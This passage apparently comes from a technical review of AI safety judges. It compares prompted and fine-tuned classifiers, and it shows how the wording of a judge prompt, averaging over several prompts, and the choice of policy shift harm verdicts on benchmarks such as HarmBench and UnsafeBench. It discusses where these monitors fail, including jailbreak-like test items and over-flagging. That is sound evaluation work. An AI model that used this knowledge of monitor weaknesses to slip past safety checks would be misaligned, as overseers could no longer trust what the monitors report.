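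A prompted judge has settings to tune as well, mainly the wording of its prompt. Alderete and colleagues describe no search for a better prompt to match the search for a learning rate. Ministral's instructions were to answer "unsafe" if the request asked for harmful content and "safe" otherwise. They contained no policy and no examples, although Aegis 2.0 comes with categories of harm. Some of the trained judges' in-domain lead may therefore be the label mismatch from the Guwahati study again. (The tuned encoders don't have published scores on the other sources, so more effort on the training side might have narrowed the reversal too.)

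A fair comparison of prompting and training would have to meet several conditions:

- Both judges need the policy behind the labels, one in its prompt and the other through its training examples.
- Both need the same labelled data for development. The team can use it to choose a prompt for one judge and a learning rate for the other, as long as nobody touches the test items.
- Both should see the same text. In the Fiddler study, the decoders that wrote verdicts received only the first 128 tokens of a request, and 81% of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks are longer than that. Ministral received up to 211 tokens and the judges with a head up to 256, so truncation can't explain why the latter did worse.
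- The results should cover several training runs and several prompts. In-domain scores for the same kind of judge had a standard deviation of at most 2 points between runs, but for false alarms on OR-Bench it was between 9 and 20 points. A single run could easily have made a judge look twice as good or bad as it usually is.
- The team should compare false alarms at the same recall, on the training source and on others.

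### The same models before and after training

In *Omni-UBench*, also from October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models and trained guard models on requests with text, images, audio and video. They also fine-tuned several of the general-purpose models, which allows a comparison that the Fiddler study lacks, between the same model before and after fine-tuning. Every model received the same judge prompt, which named ten categories of harm.

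Their overall score combines three others. Safety ($S$) measures how well a judge detects harmful requests and jailbreaks, and utility ($U$) how often it lets ordinary requests through. Reliability ($R$) is based on false alarms on harmless items that resemble jailbreaks, and on items whose text, image, audio or video the researchers had blanked out. The overall score is the geometric mean,

$$(S \times U \times R)^{1/3}$$

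so one very low component pulls the whole score down. The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has a respectable safety score of 80.3, but it earns it by flagging nearly everything. With a utility of 34.5 and a reliability of 12.2, its overall score is 32.3.

The best judge was MiMo-V2.5, an untuned model with 311 billion parameters, which scored 91.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also untuned, came next with 87.6. The best trained guard model, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. Small untuned models were far behind. Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 5.6 billion parameters, scored 46.1, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the lowest score in the benchmark, 32.3.

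The next table compares five of the models before and after training. All the overall scores after training, and some of those before, are calculated from the published components.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 80.3 → 87.1 | 34.5 → 96.8 | 12.2 → 61.5 | 32.3 → 80.3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (5.6B) | 36.3 → 80.5 | 53.0 → 95.7 | 51.1 → 64.6 | 46.1 → 79.2 |
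| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 → 87.4 | 94.8 → 96.8 | 72.4 → 55.7 | 79.8 → 77.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (9B) | 47.6 → 79.8 | 99.3 → 98.5 | 95.4 → 64.7 | 76.6 → 79.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.5 → 87.2 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 88.6 → 76.2 | 84.9 → 85.7 |

Training greatly improved the two models that started as poor judges. It barely changed the overall scores of the other three, because they detected more harm but also raised more false alarms on harmless items that looked suspicious. For example, Wang and colleagues paired harmless images with instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 45% of these pairs before training and 88% after. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 25% to 47%.

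This resembles the trained classifiers' behaviour on OR-Bench, and here neither model size nor family can be the cause. Training doesn't always have this effect, however. OmniGuard-7B started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and flagged only 3% of the harmless images, but it scored lower on jailbreaks, with 60.6 compared with 70.0 for the untrained model and 95.4 for Wang and colleagues' version. The choice of training data and method seems to determine which kind of error a trained judge makes.

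Four language models voted on some of the benchmark's labels, which may favour judges similar to those models, although the researchers checked samples and corrected doubtful cases by hand. The researchers' fine-tuned models had an advantage on some test sets because the 9,426 training examples included different items from the same sources.

### Trained encoders and prompted judges on replies

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran a related comparison at the consulting firm PwC. They trained Ettin encoders on 563,216 pairs of request and reply, labelled by a majority vote of seven judges, and tested them on 42,899 pairs from two other benchmarks, AILuminate and JailbreakBench. In the table, each prompted judge is named after its prompt, with the underlying model in brackets.

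| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | prompted | 74% | 79% | 0.77 |
| SorryBench (GPT-4o mini) | prompted | 59% | 89% | 0.71 |
| JailbreakBench (Llama 3.3 70B) | prompted | 78% | 51% | 0.62 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | trained | 52% | 58% | 0.55 |
| Ettin, 400 million | trained | 30% | 85% | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 44% | 34% | 0.39 |
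| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | prompted | 19% | 99% | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 24% | 45% | 0.31 |
| StrongReject (Claude Haiku 4.5) | prompted | 17% | 90% | 0.29 |

Three prompted judges did better than the trained encoders, which fits the reversal, but two did worse. The prompted judges differ from one another more than the best of them differs from the encoders, so an overall result for prompting wouldn't be very informative here.

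The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Two of the three best judges use the scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the test items. The encoders were trained on a vote that included several of the weaker judges, and the seven judges agreed only slightly beyond chance (a kappa of 0.23, using a version for more than two labellers).

The test labels are also puzzling. Jeon and colleagues write that the labels describe the requests and that nobody labelled the replies. If so, a judge that correctly called a refusal safe would be marked wrong whenever the request was harmful. But the published scores imply that only about 5% of the pairs are labelled harmful, which is surprisingly few for requests from benchmarks about harmful behaviour. Until this discrepancy is explained, the exact ranking of the judges deserves little weight.

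### Results that point the other way

Prompted models don't always have fewer false alarms. *Safety-Flag* compared general-purpose models with four guard models on the same items. The general-purpose models averaged a false-alarm rate of 32.9%, while the guard models ranged from 3.8% to 18.7%. WildGuard also missed a smaller share of harmful items (10.9%) than the general-purpose models did on average (18.2%). ShieldGemma had the fewest false alarms but missed half of the harmful items.

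The average includes weak judges such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose false-alarm rate on XSTest depended heavily on which letter meant "flag". Ministral is one model of similar size that did very well on OR-Bench, and another 8-billion-parameter model might not have. The guard models in *Safety-Flag* are also about twenty times larger than the Fiddler classifiers, and some of the benchmarks overlap with their training data.

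*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports strong out-of-domain results for small classifiers that learn to label requests and explain the labels at the same time. The paper's smallest model did far better than Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 models, but this is a weak comparison because Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect attempts to override instructions, not harmful content. More interestingly, this classifier, like the better Fiddler decoders, had to learn something about explanations as well as labels.

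### Using a small judge and a large one together

Small classifiers remain attractive because they are cheap and fast. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on rented computers for their whole project. In Jeon and colleagues' speed test, the smaller Ettin encoder processed 245 conversations per second, while Llama Guard 4 processed 1.3 on the same hardware. Speed matters for a filter that runs before every reply, and Fiddler advertises checks in under 80 milliseconds.

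Jeon and colleagues suggest using an encoder as a first filter and sending the harder cases to a larger judge. How well this works depends on which cases the filter sends on. Suppose the best Fiddler encoder passed only the requests it flagged to Ministral, and the system blocked a request only if both flagged it. On OR-Bench, the false-alarm rate could then be no higher than Ministral's 2.6%, and Ministral would process only about 27% of the harmless requests. But recall could be no higher than the encoder's 92.7%, because Ministral would never receive the harmful requests that the encoder missed. To catch those, the filter would also have to detect requests unlike its training data and send them on, even when the encoder classifies them as safe with high confidence.

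## Twelve wordings of the same judge prompt

Most of the uncertainty in the Fiddler comparison came from the wording of Ministral's prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the phrasing of the judge prompt, keeping the judge, the replies and the definition of harm the same. The share of one tested model's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that variation probably comes from requests for copyrighted text, so wording may matter much less for other kinds of harm.

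### Four types of prompt, three wordings of each

Zhang gave each of the 400 HarmBench requests to six models and collected one reply from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply with 12 zero-shot prompts. In all of them, a reply is harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour, and not harmful if it refuses, redirects the user or stays general.

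The prompts differ in two planned ways:

- An atomic prompt tells the judge to split the reply into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim gives actionable dangerous information. A holistic prompt asks for a single overall assessment.
- An identity prompt tells the judge that it is an experienced safety expert. A neutral prompt only describes the task.

This makes four types of prompt, and Zhang wrote three wordings of each. With only one wording per type, readers couldn't tell whether an effect came from the expert persona or from the particular sentence that introduces it. The table shows the harmful rate for DeepSeek V3, the model with the highest rates.

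| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, identity | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Atomic, neutral | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Holistic, identity | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Holistic, neutral | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The lowest and highest rates correspond to about 53 and 150 harmful replies out of 400. The difference is 24.2 points, with a 95% interval of 20.4 to 28.7. Rewording within a single type (atomic with an identity) changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. Unreadable outputs are unlikely to explain these differences, because every prompt produced a similar share of them (3.6% to 5.4%).

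A reader would struggle to guess from the prompts which wording is stricter. One holistic neutral prompt opens with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and another with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". DeepSeek's rate was 20.3% with the first and 37.5% with the second, although the first sounds stricter, if anything, because it mentions potential harm.

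The planned differences had smaller effects than wording. Averaged over all six models, the rate was 13.6% for holistic prompts and 10.7% for atomic ones, and 12.9% for neutral prompts and 11.4% for identity ones. Zhang compares these gaps with an average swing of 10.8 points within a type. That exaggerates the contrast, because the gap between the highest and lowest of several results is normally larger than the gap between two averages. If we compare only averages, the first wordings gave 11.0%, the second 8.4% and the third 17.0%. Wording still had the largest effect, but the gap between wordings was about three to six times as large as the planned differences, rather than four to seven times.

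### The third wording

For all four types of prompt, the third wording gave the highest average across the six models and the second gave the lowest. If Zhang had written the wordings independently, the same order would appear in all four types only about once in 216 tries. The third wordings therefore probably have something in common.

Zhang points to the persona in the third identity prompts, "a seasoned content safety specialist", which may make the judge stricter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral prompts have no persona and show the same pattern. The paper prints only the system prompts, which set up the judge's task but don't define harm. It only outlines the rest, including the message that presents each request and reply. If the unprinted text also varies between wordings, the third version may have expressed the shared definition of harm a little more strictly,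 in which case some of the swing would come from a slightly different policy.

The third wording also makes a second experiment harder to interpret. Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and GLM-5 received all the third wordings. It judged 14.2% of replies harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, which shared the other wordings. The paper describes GLM-5's rates as systematically higher, but Sonnet judged about 17.0% of replies harmful with the same third wordings in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two. MiniMax M2 was also about 3 points more lenient than Sonnet on the prompts MiniMax M2 received. A researcher who gives each judge model different prompts can mistake an effect of the prompt for a trait of the model.

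### Which models change places

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its rates are unstable, as long as it ranks models correctly. The table shows how much each model's rate changed across the twelve wordings.

| Tested model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Largest swing within one type of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
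| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |

Zhang ranked the models under each prompt and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This measure looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

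$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings that disagree about one pair have a tau of 13/15, or 0.87. The mean tau over all pairs of prompts was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), so two prompts disagreed on average about slightly less than one pair of models.

The models' rates mostly rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, so their order is much more stable than the rates themselves. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt. The unstable pairs are models with similar rates. To test these pairs, Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests and checked whether any two prompts put a pair in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of samples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet, 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, and 51.5% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax.

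These percentages sound worse than they are, because a single dissenting prompt out of 12 is enough to count. In the published rates, GLM-5 looks less safe than Sonnet under nine prompts and safer under two, with one tie. Kimi and Sonnet change places under only one prompt, by 0.6 points. (Sonnet is also the judge, so it was marking its own replies in the two least stable pairs. The study can't show whether it favoured them.)

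### Copyright requests

The paper's most important result is probably the breakdown by category. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest harmful rates in each category across the 12 prompts.

| Category | Requests | Mean harmful rate | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
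| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright requests are a quarter of the set, so a 39.6-point swing in their rate can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate for the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, about 12 points, so copyright can account for roughly four-fifths of that range. Even if every other category reached its highest and lowest rates under the same two prompts, the pooled rate on the remaining 300 requests would move by only about 3.5 points.

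The paper doesn't break down the categories for each model. DeepSeek's rate moved by about 97 replies, and there are 100 copyright requests, so nearly all of its swing could come from them. (The category figures need some caution. Their mean rates imply an overall average of 9.4%, while the rates by prompt average about 12.2%.)

The copyright requests mostly ask for song lyrics or long passages from books. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) lists examples including the lyrics of Coldplay's "Clocks" and a long passage from *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. Zhang thinks the replies are ambiguous, for instance when a model paraphrases the text. The definition of harm also fits these requests badly, because a verse of a song isn't "actionable information" in any ordinary sense but is exactly what the user asked for. The verdict therefore depends on which part of the definition the judge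 applies, and a small change in wording might be enough to change that.

*HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses a language model to judge every category except copyright. It explains that a judge would struggle to tell an attempt to reproduce a text from a new work inspired by it. Its copyright classifier instead compares chunks of the reply with chunks of the original, allowing for slight differences, so a reply counts as harmful only if it contains the protected text. Zhang's largest swing is therefore in copyright, the only category for which the benchmark's own method doesn't use a judge prompt.

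Wording can change a judge's verdicts a lot when the definition of harm doesn't settle the case. The effect seems much smaller in percentage points on the rest of HarmBench, but a swing of 5.4 points is still large for misinformation, where the mean rate is only 7.3%. The low rates also limit how far the numbers can move. Sonnet judged none of the replies to the harassment requests harmful under any prompt, which may only mean that all six models clearly refused. Replies to jailbreaks would probably include more borderline cases, and verdicts on them might vary more between the same prompts.

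### Other evidence on kinds of harm

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar contrast in agreement among six judge models given the same prompt. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but works for more than two labellers. On whether an English reply was safe, alpha was −0.04 for requests for automated decisions about people or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 0.60 for requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

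Claude Haiku 4.5 caused much of the disagreement by calling most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges didn't apply that rule. As with the song lyrics, this is a disagreement about policy. The replies to the violence requests were also easier to judge, because GPT-4o mini, which wrote all the replies, mostly refused those requests.

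The researchers also rewrote each advice reply in ten ways and checked whether each judge kept its verdict. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku. These figures probably understate the judges' consistency. Some rewrites made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, which can be a good reason to change a verdict about advice. Command A also gave matching verdicts 98% of the time, almost always "safe", which leaves very little variation for alpha to measure.

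### What human labels would add

Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows only that the prompts disagree. If people had labelled the disputed replies, the third wording might have turned out to be the most accurate of the three or the least. The 12 prompts had a mean kappa of 0.62 with one another, close to the 0.66 between the two human annotators in the Guwahati study, although the replies were different. (Researchers who have human labels can compare prompt designs by accuracy, which is a separate kind of experiment.)

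Running one prompt several times would also have helped. Zhang set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes most randomness, but did not measure how much remained. The small swing for GPT-4.1 suggests that not much remained, at least for clear replies.

*Safety-Flag* does have labels, and it tests a reworded policy with four judges on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge's main kind of error, either false alarms or missed harm, stayed the same, but the error rates were much less stable. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) report in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* that the rewording changed false-alarm rates by as much as 48 points. Swapping the two answer letters reversed the main kind of error in four combinations, all with Gemma 2 or OLMo 2.

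### Fifteen wordings for judges of images and text

Weng and colleagues first released their own rewording study in May 2026. They tested seven open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters that accept both images and text. Of the two benchmarks, UnsafeBench consists of images and HoliSafe-Bench pairs images with written requests. Both have labels, so this study can measure errors as well as disagreement.

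The researchers wrote 15 prompts that ask for U (unsafe) or S (safe) as the first token. None includes a policy. Five allow only the letter, and the other ten allow a short explanation after it. The score comes from the probabilities of the two letters, just as Shieldstral's score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

For each item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its 15 scores. The average ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. For scale, an item that scores 0.99 with 14 prompts and 0.01 with the other has a standard deviation of 0.24. Allowing the judge to add an explanation accounted for little of this variation, since 87% of the variance was between prompts with the same kind of output.

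In an extreme case, one wording made two judges rank items worse than chance. It begins "Binary safety decision required" and looks as harmless as the others. On the UnsafeBench training images, Qwen3-VL-8B's ROC-AUC was 0.76 with the typical prompt but 0.43 with this one, and Gemma 3's fell from 0.77 to 0.37. A researcher who used only that prompt might conclude that both models were useless as safety judges.

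The models were also far too confident. With a typical prompt, Gemma 3 gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.1% on the UnsafeBench test images, but only 74.9% of its labels were correct. Across all models and both benchmarks, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, so a score of 0.95 from such a judge doesn't mean a 95% chance that the item is unsafe.

Items whose scores varied widely across prompts were harder to judge. In the tenth of items with the largest spread, the average prompt was wrong 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 13% to 40% in the tenth with the smallest. An operator could use the spread to choose items for human review, but picking those whose average score was closest to 0.5 usually worked better.

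### Averaging several prompts

The simplest remedy is to run several prompts and average their scores, which needs no labels. Weng and colleagues measured the benefit with $-\log p$, the standard training loss. They tried every set of 3, 5, 7 and 10 prompts and took the median result for each size. The table averages these medians over the seven models and two benchmarks.

| Prompts averaged | Typical loss | Share of the full gain |
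|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 76% |
| 7 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 15 | 0.68 | 100% |

Three prompts therefore give most of the benefit while using three times as much compute as one. The average of all 15 prompts had a lower loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

The 60% comes from averaging three scores. When the researchers compared 13 ways of combining all 15 scores, taking the median, or middle score, came last. Suppose a harmless image gets 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05 from three prompts. The median is 0.98, which is confidently wrong and gives a loss of 3.9. The average is 0.67, which is also wrong but much less confident, and gives a loss of 1.1.

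The example also suggests that averaging helps mostly by greatly reducing overconfidence. Giving every item a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, about the same as the average of 15 prompts and much better than a typical single prompt. Averaging does much less to help the judge tell unsafe items from safe ones. The averaged score had a higher ROC-AUC than the typical prompt in only 9 of the 14 combinations.

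With labelled data, an operator can choose a single prompt instead of averaging over 15. The researchers used the UnsafeBench training labels to choose one prompt for each model and fit a correction that turns its scores into more realistic probabilities. They also fitted a correction to the 15-prompt average. On UnsafeBench test images, the single prompt had a lower loss than the average for all seven models, with a fifteenth of the computation. On HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting, the average did better for six of the seven. Averaging seems worth the extra computation mainly when the operator has no labels or expects the traffic to differ from the labelled data.

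The researchers set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on the UnsafeBench training data, but on HoliSafe-Bench, the second benchmark, the rate was 19.5% for the corrected single prompt and 17.4% for the corrected average.

Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range of results from several wordings, but didn't test combinations of prompts. For DeepSeek V3, the 12 prompts average about 26%. This average would be easier to reproduce than the result of any one prompt, but if the prompts differ on whether song lyrics count as harm, it mixes two definitions and doesn't give the right rate under either. The range would at least show readers that the results differ. A written rule on copyright, or HarmBench's own text comparison, could remove much of the difference.

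## Five judge-prompt designs checked against human labels

Zhang's twelve prompts produced different verdicts on the same replies, but without human labels nobody could tell which prompt was right. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) paired 37 general-purpose models with five judge-prompt designs and compared the verdicts with a person's. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96, when its prompt contained rules and two worked examples.

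The 534 test items come from eight datasets. Six contain replies that may be undesirable: harmful behaviour (113 items), illegal activity (86), harm to a brand (75), personal information (58), malicious code or phishing text (50) and jailbreaks (34). The other two are about whether two statements mean the same thing (50) and whether an answer is factually correct (68), so more than a fifth of the items are unrelated to safety.

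A single annotator labelled everything, so the 0.96 measures agreement with one person, and nobody knows how closely a second annotator would have agreed. The datasets are also roughly half positive and half negative, so precision would be much lower on real traffic, where positives are rarer.

### What the five prompts contain

All five prompts ask for a verdict, such as "harmful" or "not_harmful", and an explanation of at most 50 words.

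| Design | What the prompt contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, verdict first | a short definition of each label | slightly worse on average than explanation first; dropped |
| Basic, explanation first | the same definitions, with the output order reversed | kept |
| Detailed criteria | five rules, for instance that dodging the question is fine and that good intentions don't excuse dangerous content | kept |
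| Worked examples | the five rules and two replies that the researchers had already judged | kept; the best design for GPT-4o |
| Self-assessment | the five rules, plus instructions to write an answer of its own, compare the two and check the reasoning | worse and less consistent than the two designs above; dropped |

The design with worked examples is a few-shot prompt, though Biskupski and Kleber call it "chain of thought", the usual name for having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The detailed-criteria prompt also puts the explanation first, and the two differ only in the examples. One example, labeled harmful, is a reply that condemns robbery and then gives a tip on how to commit it. The other is a plain refusal.

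Even the basic prompts include a short policy, which instructs the judge to flag anything that could be used for harmful behaviour, whatever the assistant's intent or warnings. Comparing basic with detailed criteria therefore measures the value of a longer policy over a short one. It can't show how much a policy adds to a prompt that has none, like the prompts Weng and colleagues used.

### Larger models made better use of longer prompts

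The researchers narrowed the set of models in stages. They first checked whether each model could answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Seven models failed too often to continue, six of which had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers then ran the other 30 models with all five prompts on about 30 items from each dataset. To stay in, a small model needed an average F1 of 0.85 over the five prompts, and a large or proprietary one needed more than 0.90. They also removed a few models for being slow, and three of OpenAI's reasoning models because a content filter kept blocking the test items. They tested the final twelve models on the full datasets with the three remaining prompts.

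| Models | Average F1 in the first test | Best design on the full datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 billion parameters (11 models) | below 0.85, except Qwen2.5 7B | basic or detailed criteria, for Qwen2.5 7B |
| Gemma 2 9B | at least 0.85 | basic or detailed criteria |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, Mistral Small 24B | above 0.90 | basic or detailed criteria |
| Qwen2.5 14B | above 0.90 | worked examples |
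| Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | above 0.90 | longer prompts, especially worked examples |
| GPT-4o | above 0.90 | worked examples (0.96) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro | above 0.90 | basic or detailed criteria |

Biskupski and Kleber conclude that only larger models benefit from the extra guidance. That is plausible, but the evidence among open models depends on the three with at least 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro do not fit the pattern. The paper's own conclusion lowers the threshold to 14 billion. Size did not guarantee a good score either, since Gemma 2 27B failed the first test. All of these models were also about a year old or more when the paper appeared, so newer small models might handle long prompts better.

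In Pinzuti and colleagues' emotional-safety data, examples helped even a 1-billion-parameter model, but they added far more information there because the zero-shot prompt gave only the class names.

The small models struggled partly with output format. On the 34 jailbreak items, which contain two exchanges each, open models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly gave usable output only 74% to 85% of the time when the prompt had worked examples, which means losing between five and nine items. The researchers weight each dataset's F1 by the number of usable outputs, which suggests that the lost items didn't count against the judge. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o also sometimes refused to judge offensive material. A live filter would have to handle items without a usable judgment somehow, and the score doesn't reflect the consequences.

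*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also suggests that prompt choice matters less for larger models. It compares three judge prompts using macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the possible labels. The choice of prompt changed the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 1 point, and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 8.4. These averages cover five criteria, including safety, and hide some large differences. For a single judge and language, the best and worst prompts were between 5.5 and 9.6 points apart on average, depending on the criterion. In 36 of 84 combinations of judge and language, each of the three prompts was the best on at least one criterion. A team building a safety judge should therefore choose its prompt using safety labels, because the best prompt for judging truthfulness may not be the best for judging safety.

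### Reasoning and a second opinion

The two basic prompts give a fairly clean test of reasoning, since they differ in whether the judge explains itself before or after its verdict. Putting the explanation first helped slightly on average, and helped smaller models more. (Whether reasoning still helps a judge that may raise almost no false alarms is a separate problem, which Chegini and colleagues studied.)

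The self-assessment prompt asks for even more reasoning. The judge writes its own answer to the user's question, compares it with the assistant's, and then looks for errors in its own thinking. Scores were generally lower than with the same rules without these steps, and the longer outputs cost more. One possible reason for the lower scores, which the paper doesn't test, is that the judge's own answer is a poor standard for comparison. If the judge would have refused the request, even a harmless, helpful reply will look different from its own.

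Biskupski and Kleber also tried a second-level judge, which receives the original task and the first verdict and can overrule that verdict. The same model served as both judges. They tested this with six models and the three remaining prompts, and nearly every combination got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost 0.01 of F1, which might be noise, since 1% of 534 items is about five verdicts. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B dropped the most. Qwen2.5 7B also made many more formatting errors, because the reviewing task is longer and more complicated.

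The paper cites earlier work which found that language models often make their answers worse when asked to check them without outside feedback. This makes sense here, because the reviewer is the same model reading the same reply, with no new information except the first judge's verdict. We can infer little from this result about a reviewer from another model family, such as the third model that settles disagreements in BanglaShield.

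The researchers ran every combination of the 12 models and three prompts five times at temperature 0, and the runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time. Randomness is therefore less likely to explain much of Zhang's 24-point swing for DeepSeek V3.

### Trained judges on unfamiliar kinds of harm

The study includes five models already trained as judges or filters. Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma are guard models. Prometheus 2 is a general-purpose grader that accepts custom criteria. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B with the basic prompt as a baseline because it is similar in size.

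All five did worse than the baseline on average. ShieldGemma performed close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 applied the new criteria to some extent but did poorly on brand harm, which has little in common with the crimes and hazards in Meta's policy. Prometheus 2 beat the baseline only on personal information. Granite 3 Guardian was the best of the five and beat the baseline on four of six datasets within its intended use.

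This fits the earlier results, in which a guard model's score fell when the labels followed a policy other than its own. However, the test probably makes the trained judges look worse than they are, for two reasons. The researchers gave the guard models an adapted version of the basic prompt instead of the format each was trained on. They gave Prometheus 2 its native prompt but asked for a two-way verdict and supplied no reference answer, and they suggest that either of these could explain its low score.

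The baseline, Qwen2.5 7B, also had an advantage because it was the only one of five general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pass the first test, which used some of the same items. The trained models had not been selected in this way. Granite 3 Guardian might have looked rather good against a typical prompted model of that size, which scored below 0.85 in the first test.

### Improving a prompt step by step

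Biskupski and Kleber read the explanations that three of the judges gave. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ were good. The few that weren't mostly came from a reading of the task that differed from the annotator's, and the researchers conclude that the prompt should define the task more clearly. This is the basic move in prompt iteration, which usually goes as follows:

1. Draft a prompt with the policy, the output format and a rule for doubtful cases.
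2. Collect labelled items and split them into a development set and a test set. Put all replies to the same request in the same set, and remove duplicates.
3. Run the prompt on the development set and record false alarms, missed harm and unreadable outputs separately.
4. Read the errors and sort them by cause.
5. Change the prompt to deal with one cause, and run the whole development set again to see what else the change affected.
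6. When the gains stop, freeze the prompt along with the model version, the threshold and the program that reads the output.
7. Score the frozen judge once on the test set, and report that figure.

Reading the errors is the most useful step, because errors that look identical in the score need different remedies. Three models in the study answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". Restricting the output would fix this format error. Zhang's song lyrics fall into a gap in the policy, which needs a written rule. Other errors come from wrong labels. A team should correct those labels, but it should check a sample of the verdicts scored as correct just as carefully, or the labels will drift towards the judge's verdicts. In the remaining cases, the policy is clear and the label is right, but the model still gets it wrong. A worked example or a better model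 may help with these.

The cooking judge's policy covers anything that could injure someone in the kitchen. If the judge flags "Sharpen your knives every month" because knives are dangerous, the team could add a rule that ordinary use of kitchen tools is safe. The judge might then pass that advice but also start to pass "Catch the knife if it falls", so the team has to score the whole set again after each change.

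Two versions of a prompt usually agree on most items, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the items where they disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 300 items, and the new version is right on 13 of those and the old version on the other 7, the new version's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher. The standard error of that gain is about $\sqrt{20}/300$, or 1.5 points, so the new version may be no better.

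If a team revises the prompt because it dislikes the test result, the test set has become a second development set, and the team needs new items for the final score.

### Automatic prompt optimisers

DSPy, a programming framework, can automate some of this work. A developer specifies a model's inputs and outputs and supplies labelled items and a metric, and an optimiser searches for a better prompt. One optimiser tries many random sets of examples and keeps the set with the best validation score. Two others, described in *MoMHa* (2026), change the wording of the instructions. MIPROv2 has a language model propose a range of instructions and uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which to try next. GEPA has a language model review how a prompt performed and rewrite it. It also keeps a varied pool of candidates, so a prompt that does unusually well on a few hard items can stay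 in the pool even if its average score is mediocre.

Published before-and-after results for safety judges still provide limited evidence. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, used DSPy to improve a zero-shot judge that detects jailbreaks with GPT-4o mini. They had planned to optimise the instructions too, but Microsoft's content filter blocked so many requests that they optimised only the examples.

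| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Blocked prompts |
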